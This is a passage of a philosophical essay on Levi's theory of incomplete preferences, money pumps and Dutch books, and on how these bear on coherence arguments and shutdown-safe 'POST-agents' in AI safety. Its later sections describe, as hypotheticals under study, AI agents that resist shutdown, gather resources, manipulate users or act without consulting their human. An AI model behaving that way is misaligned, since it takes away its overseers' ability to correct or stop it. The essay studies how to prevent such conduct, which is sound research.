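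Levi's agent does not have this problem. If two options have the same utility on every permissible function, swapping them does not change any plan's expected utility on any of those functions, so admissible plans stay admissible. If the agent is undecided about the value of a million, there may be no sum of money with the same utility as the gamble on all its functions, and then the principle does not apply. Levi's rule can still permit the agent to go down and pay the $10 if it expects to play safe later. For example, on a function that gives the million a utility of 0.85, going up is worth 0.0935 and going down is worth almost 0.10. An agent that also considered worst outcomes at the first choice would go up, but E-admissibility alone does not require this.

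Edward McClennen and Peter Hammond both replied to Seidenfeld. According to the *Editors' Note* to the exchange, McClennen would rather give up Independence than completeness, and Hammond would weaken neither. In *Ordering and Independence* (1988), McClennen objected that the principle about substituting equally good options is too close to Independence to serve as an argument for it. He also thought that an agent could be resolute, adopting the best plan and sticking to it. A resolute agent would go up, take the gamble if E happened, and pay no fee. Rabinowicz later argued in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) that an agent can combine such resolve with foresight.

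Seidenfeld answered the charge of circularity by proving that the substitution principle follows from two other conditions: an agent judges the plans it can carry out by a single preference ordering, and it finds those plans by backward induction. Rabinowicz objected that if an agent will be indifferent between two later moves, backward induction doesn't tell it which one it will make. The agent might assume that it will follow its plan unless it has a reason to depart from it, or it might treat the tied moves as equally likely. Rabinowicz argued that the proof fails on either assumption. The proof would succeed with a looser test of which plans the agent can carry out, but then someone who rejects Independence would have no reason to accept the single-ordering condition.

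In *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility* (2000), Seidenfeld replied that his proof concerns agents whose preferences are stable. Suppose an agent is indifferent between lotteries A and B but prefers a coin toss between B and a prize C to a coin toss between A and C. Seidenfeld argued that this agent cannot remain indifferent between A and B at every later choice. Rabinowicz disputed what stability requires in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (2000). Seidenfeld then gave a case in *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts* (2000) in which two plans are admissible in the same sequential decision although the agent strictly prefers one of them.

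Rabinowicz seems to have the stronger argument. An agent can let its earlier plan break a later tie without making itself worse off, and if a tiny bonus on the other move would make it switch, it was indifferent between the moves all along. Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, is more favourable to Seidenfeld. She agrees that the dispute depends entirely on how to model future choices between equally good branches, but finds his argument much more persuasive on this reading than on the ones his critics attacked. She also considers how one might still resist it.

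Elga and Gustafsson argue against the same opponents without relying on the substitution principle. Suppose, in the two-urn case, that an agent with complete preferences prefers betting on the known urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. The agent then learns whether the two balls match. If they match, a bet on red from one urn wins exactly when a bet on red from the other does, so the agent is indifferent between them. The same holds for black. If they do not match, completeness requires the agent to find one of the red bets at least as good as the other. If that is the unknown red bet, the agent initially preferred the known red bet but would be willing to exchange it for the unknown one whatever it learned. If it is the known red bet, the same reversal occurs with the black bets, because with unmatched balls the known red bet wins exactly when the unknown black one does. Elga and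 Gustafsson show that an agent who foresees such a reversal is open to a money pump.

This argument fails against Levi's agent for two reasons. The agent chose the known ticket without preferring it, and it need not rank the red bets after learning that the balls differ. This supports Seidenfeld's claim that the two ways of weakening expected utility theory really differ. It does not show that Levi's way is free of problems, and Hammond's criticism still applies to it.

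*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) develops Hammond's approach further. The approach requires a theory of choice to cover every finite decision tree, including whatever remains of a tree after some moves. It also requires that only consequences matter. The career exchanges show how Levi's rule conflicts with this. In a single choice among A+, B and A, the rule forbids A. If the agent instead chooses among the same careers through two exchanges, the rule permits both exchanges and the agent may end up with A, even though the available consequences are the same.

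Steele rejects Hammond's argument for the expected utility axioms but offers a replacement, modelled on the diachronic Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss, and it is diachronic if the bets come at different times. If such losses are a sign of irrationality, her argument counts against Levi as well as against those who drop Independence. She thinks Seidenfeld's distinction between the two positions becomes important for people who deny that such losses matter, as Levi did.

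### Sure losses and taxes

Rabinowicz had devised a money pump that works even on agents with foresight. The trader makes an offer at each of three stages and repeats it if the agent refuses. Rabinowicz used it against cyclical preferences, but it also works on the career chooser with the salaries given above, because the chooser's choices are cyclical. The chooser trades A+ for B, B for A, and A for A+, losing a tenth of a point on both functions each time.

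At the last stage the agent will accept whatever trade is offered. Knowing this, it can work out that refusing at the first stage would leave it with A after two fees, while accepting would leave it with A+ after three. A+ less 0.3 is better than A less 0.2 on both functions, so it accepts. It makes all three trades, even though it foresees that it will end up with the A+ it started with, less 0.3 points.

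Levi, in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002), argued that such cases prove nothing about rational preference. At the first stage the agent can only trade or not trade. Refusing all three offers would be better than accepting them, but the agent cannot choose this at the first stage, because it does not control its later choices and "can only predict" them. It never chooses an option when a better one is available. Levi compared the agent's losses to a tax on having certain preferences, and held that being liable to a tax does not make anyone irrational.

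Levi thought differently about bets offered all at once. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1/2 to each of two incompatible propositions and 3/4 to the claim that one or the other is true, when the probability axioms require 1. For each proposition, they will pay $10 for a bet that returns $20 if it is true. They will also sell, for $15, a bet that returns $20 if either is true. The payouts cancel out, so they lose $5 whatever happens. Levi considered this a sound argument against their probabilities, because they could have refused all three bets.

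Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* (2006), accepted that his agent chose no dominated option but denied that this separates the two kinds of case. The agent might be able to decide on the whole series of trades at the start but not think of doing so, and lose by considering each offer as it comes. The person with the three bets is in the same position, because they too could consider the whole package and would then refuse it. In both cases the loss comes from deciding piecemeal. Rabinowicz concluded that neither argument shows an agent's attitudes to be irrational in themselves. Each shows only what attitudes an agent needs if it wants to be able to decide things one at a time without such losses. Piecemeal decisions are harder to avoid when the choices are spread over time.

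One of his examples helps Levi. Suppose someone expects that they may be brainwashed into doubting a proposition. They now give it a probability of 3/4 conditional on their later probability being 1/2 or less, and they think there is a one in five chance of that. A bookmaker sells them two bets. The first costs 1 and pays 5 if the doubt sets in. The second costs 15, pays 20 if the proposition is true, and is refunded if the doubt never sets in. If the doubt does set in, the bookmaker buys back the second bet for 10. If the doubt never sets in, they lose 1 on the first bet. If it does, they gain 4 on the first bet and lose 5 on the second. They therefore lose 1 either way, even though it is sensible to distrust the opinions one would hold after being brainwashed.

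Rabinowicz's parity argument succeeds against Levi's confidence in simultaneous Dutch books, but it does little to restore the case against incomplete preferences. If the career chooser can commit itself to a whole plan, Levi's rule applies to the plans. It forbids any plan that ends in A when another ends in A+, and any plan in which the chooser pays three fees to keep what it could have kept for free. If the chooser cannot commit itself, the better plan is not among its options, and Levi's reply holds. In the remaining case, the chooser could commit itself but doesn't consider doing so. It overlooks an option, and it could correct that mistake without ranking the two careers.

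## Coherence theorems and AI agents with incomplete preferences

Many researchers in AI safety have argued that advanced AI agents will behave as if they maximize expected utility. This coherence argument has two premises. The first is that, according to certain "coherence theorems", an agent that does not behave this way is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, which is a plan whose result the agent likes less than the result of another plan open to it. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its proponents often add that such an agent would probably gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any goal.

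An agent with incomplete preferences has no single utility function to maximize, so the coherence argument needs a reason to think that incompleteness leads to dominated strategies. Levi's reply to money pumps is that they only penalize certain preferences and don't show them to be irrational. This reply is not enough here because the coherence argument is a prediction about AI agents, and developers might well get rid of an agent that kept incurring the penalty, whether or not it was rational.

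### What the theorems assume

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems of the kind the argument needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has completeness as an axiom, and neither it nor Savage's theorem mentions dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem from statistics comes closest. It connects undominated policies for acting on observations with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley added that the money pumps *Money-Pump Arguments* gives for the other axioms also assume completeness.

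One critic replied that every theorem has assumptions and that a summary in plain English need not list them all. Adding the words "with complete and transitive preferences" makes the claim about dominated strategies correct. The critic also offered a small theorem about an agent that has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, but conceded that this set-up implicitly assumed completeness. He agreed on the main point, that coherence theorems could not establish a danger from AI without a separate argument that AI systems will have goals, though he found such arguments plausible.

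A stronger defence is that completeness is a reasonable assumption about anything that acts, because an agent faced with two options has to do something. On this view, an agent that always takes the same option prefers it, and one that sometimes takes each is indifferent. Thornley replies that the bonus test from the career example can show from an agent's behaviour across several choices that its preferences are incomplete, even though it never fails to choose.

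### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley also proposed that agents avoid the money pump by never choosing an option they strictly disprefer to one they previously turned down. Under this policy, a career chooser that has given up A+ for B must then refuse A, because it prefers A+ to A. It keeps B, which doesn't go against its preferences because it prefers neither A+ nor A to B.

Thornley argued that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent turns down an option A for a later choice only if at least one result there is no worse than A. Suppose the policy then ruled out B because B was worse than A, and left only C, which the agent liked less than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Every result of the later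 choice would then be worse than A, so the agent would not have turned A down.

Levi's rule does not include this policy but allows it as a secondary criterion, because both A and B are V-admissible at the second exchange. A chooser that ranks the policy above salary also avoids Rabinowicz's three-stage pump. It may still pay one fee to exchange A+ for B, but it will then refuse A however often the trader repeats the offer.

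Sami Petersen formalized the idea later in 2023. His agent chooses among whole plans. A plan is permissible if no plan still available is preferable to it now or was preferable to it earlier. The full rule also excludes any plan that the agent values equally with an excluded plan. Petersen proved that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could foresee. The result holds for decision trees of any size, including trees with chance events, as long as the agent's preferences are stable. This refutes the first premise of the coherence argument, because the agent avoids dominated strategies without complete preferences.

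Petersen then asked whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, a process he called trammelling. This can happen when the agent receives options it did not expect. If the career chooser gives up A+ for B without expecting any further offer and is then offered A, it has to keep B, although it does not rank B above A. But Petersen proved that if options fall into groups, with every pair comparable within a group and no pair comparable across groups, the agent always remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are groups. In the example, A and A+ form one group and B another, so the choice between A+ and B stays open.

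The limit depends on comparability being transitive, which it need not be for Levi's agents. Career A with an eleven-point bonus is worth 21 and 11, so it beats both A and B on both functions. It is therefore comparable with each, but A and B are not comparable with each other. So this proof does not show how far surprises could narrow the choices of Levi's agents.

### Would the agent complete its own preferences?

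In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that an agent with incomplete preferences has reason to complete them. They imagine sharing a pizza that they can exchange for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. John therefore vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They could do better with a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, they end up with anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Once neither uses his veto, they act as if they shared a complete ranking.

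The careers show where the gain comes from. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start with A or B. If it starts with A, it will be offered B, and if it starts with B, it will be offered A+. It can fix its policy in advance.

| Policy | Expected utility, first function | Expected utility, second function |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both exchanges | 5 | 5 |
| Exchange A for B only | 0 | 10 |
| Exchange B for A+ only | 10.5 | 0.5 |
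| Make both exchanges | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Making both exchanges is better on both functions than refusing both. But an agent that makes both acts as if it ranked B above A and A+ above B.

Thornley replied that the veto is only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. He proposed the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule of Brian Weatherson's. Under this rule, an agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all the agent's utility functions and better on at least one, and chooses freely among the rest. An agent that looks ahead and follows the rule already avoids the loss, so it has nothing to gain from a contract. An agent that does not look ahead will not notice the loss, so it has no reason to change. Thornley granted that a far-sighted designer might still complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but pointed out that this is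 different from claiming that advanced agents will complete their own. The argument also depends on which trades the designer expects. If the agent is as likely to miss A+ by choosing A as to miss B+ by choosing B, committing it to either career leaves the chance of a loss at one half.

Wentworth objected that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which trades it will be offered, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain future offer as a lottery and apply the same rule. Petersen's theorem supports him, since it does not depend on the size of the tree.

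Wentworth and Lorell are nevertheless right about an important point: any agent that chooses a V-admissible plan and carries it out behaves, while the plan lasts, just like an agent that maximizes one permissible function. For example, of the four policies in the table, Levi's rule forbids refusing both exchanges and permits the other three, because each of them is best on some weighted average of the two functions. (Making both exchanges is best when the first function has a weight between 0.45 and 0.5.)

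The Caprice Rule is looser because, like Sen's rule, it permits undominated plans that aren't best on any function. But suppose the agent can choose between plans by lottery. If a plan isn't best on any weighted average of the functions, some lottery is better than it on every function, just as a coin toss beat the leaders' compromise at 0.4. So with enough lotteries available, the Caprice Rule also permits only plans that an ordinary maximizer could choose.

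The agent's preferences remain incomplete only in the sense that it could have followed a different function, and may do so in a separate problem. Petersen thought this was enough to make a complete ranking a poor predictor of the agent's choices. Suppose the agent takes B when A, A+ and B are available. An observer might conclude that it is indifferent between A+ and B, and predict that it will certainly take B+ when the options are A+, B and B+. But the agent may take A+. Wentworth was more interested in what the agent does once it has a plan. If it freely chose a plan in which nobody shuts it down and then protected that plan, the fact that it could have chosen differently would not be reassuring. Thornley also acknowledged the unsolved problem that an agent with incomplete preferences may be indifferent to completing them. The threat of dominated strategies gives it no reason to complete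 them, but it may have no reason to resist the change either.

### Will AI avoid exploitation?

Bales questions the second premise of the coherence argument, that advanced AI agents will avoid such losses. Developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, which should make the systems harder to exploit, but they will remove a weakness only if doing so is worthwhile. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclical preferences even when every member's preferences are transitive, yet their companies survive in competitive markets. A money pump does harm only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Such a person could often use fraud or threats instead, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent against those. Removing every such weakness would also take effort away from other improvements, and fully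 maximizing expected utility over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable.

Bales concludes that training will probably push AI agents towards expected utility maximization, especially where exploitation is a serious risk, but not necessarily all the way. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for the purpose of modelling how AI will behave, though he doesn't defend this view in detail. His weaker conclusion is more plausible than the original one, but it gives little guidance about any particular gap in an agent's preferences. A gap that is hard to exploit might survive a lot of training.

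### Agents that allow shutdown

Thornley wants to use such a gap to make AI agents safe even if training fails to give them the right goals. An agent with complete preferences will usually care when it is shut down, and so have a reason to resist or seek shutdown. He therefore proposes training "POST-agents", which have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a trajectory being a possible course of the agent's operation up to shutdown. Suppose an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown, leaving a 90 per cent chance that it comes early, or give up one paperclip to reduce that chance to 10 per cent. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip before an early shutdown or three before a late one. If it resists, it makes none or two. Resisting yields more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2, so an ordinary maximizer resists. Thornley adds a principle that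 an agent with no preference between two lotteries will not give anything up to shift probability from one to the other. A POST-agent that follows it compares the options at each length separately. It allows shutdown because doing so yields one paperclip rather than none if shutdown comes early, and three rather than two if it comes late.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce the required gap. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which simple agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button to make the game longer. The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing games of the same length. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in both.

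Thorstad objects that this measure of success ignores a loss. An agent gets the maximum score for playing a short game perfectly, even if pressing the button would have let it collect far more coins. Adding coins that the agent can reach only in a longer game can make this loss arbitrarily large. He calls this a high "safety tax" and thinks existing arguments have not shown that the danger justifies it. Some of the loss is intended, since an agent that extends its operation whenever it could achieve more is the kind that might resist shutdown. But the loss matters when the user wants the agent to keep working, and results from small grids do not show how large it would be in practice.

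*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also uses incomplete preferences, but attributes them to the human whom an AI assistant is trying to help. People who train language models usually ask human judges to pick the better of two answers. A judge who cannot rank the answers but has to pick one may choose differently on different occasions. The assistant then mistakes unresolved values for errors, and under some conditions this gives it a reason to act without consulting the human. Benavoli and colleagues therefore let the human leave options unranked. They describe both maximality and E-admissibility as ways of modelling the human's choices, and their main result about deferring to the human holds under either. For shutdown, they give the human's instruction absolute priority over the task rather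 than relying on incompleteness.

### Levi's rule and the AI proposals

Neither Wentworth and Lorell nor Petersen cites Levi, so *Hard Choices* is connected to this debate by its arguments rather than by influence. Levi's most useful contribution is his case that incomplete preferences can survive careful reflection. His view that even a superhuman reasoner should sometimes have indeterminate probabilities counts against the idea that incomplete preferences are only a symptom of confusion, which more capable agents might be expected to outgrow. But he was describing what rationality allows, and training could produce an agent with complete preferences even if rationality does not require them. Thornley needs incompleteness to be possible to train and likely to last, but he does not need it to be rational.

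Levi's reasons for accepting incompleteness also fit POST-agents poorly. His agents are in suspense between values they take seriously, and he hoped that inquiry would often reduce the conflict. A POST-agent that settled the relative value of short and long trajectories through inquiry would no longer be safe. A POST-agent's preferences between the two must stay incomplete however much either improves, whereas Levi's career chooser would take A over B for a large enough bonus.

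Levi's rule is stricter than maximality, but the two permit the same options when a POST-agent with a complete ranking within each length chooses between trajectories whose results are certain. Both permit the best trajectory of each length, because it is maximal and also best on a utility function that favours that length.

When the agent chooses between gambles, neither rule is strict enough. If one permissible function counts only paperclips, resisting shutdown is E-admissible in the example above. Ruling out that function would not solve the problem, because every utility function that favours more paperclips at each length also favours giving up paperclips for some change in length. If a function ranks a long trajectory with two paperclips above a short one with one, it favours giving up a paperclip to replace a nearly certain short trajectory with a nearly certain long one. If it does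 not, it must rank the short trajectory above a long one with only one paperclip, and then it favours a similar trade for an early shutdown. Thornley's agent avoids both trades only because it ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. Levi could not accept this as a general principle, since he required every permissible function to value gambles by their expected utility.

Levi's secondary criteria offer another way to get the same behaviour. If some of the agent's permissible functions favour short trajectories strongly enough, allowing shutdown is also E-admissible, and a rule of obeying shutdown requests could then settle the choice. But the agent would have to recognize what counts as resisting shutdown, including subtle cases such as manipulating its user. Thornley designed POST-agents not to depend on this ability, because he thinks it would be hard to train agents to grasp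 such a complex concept reliably.
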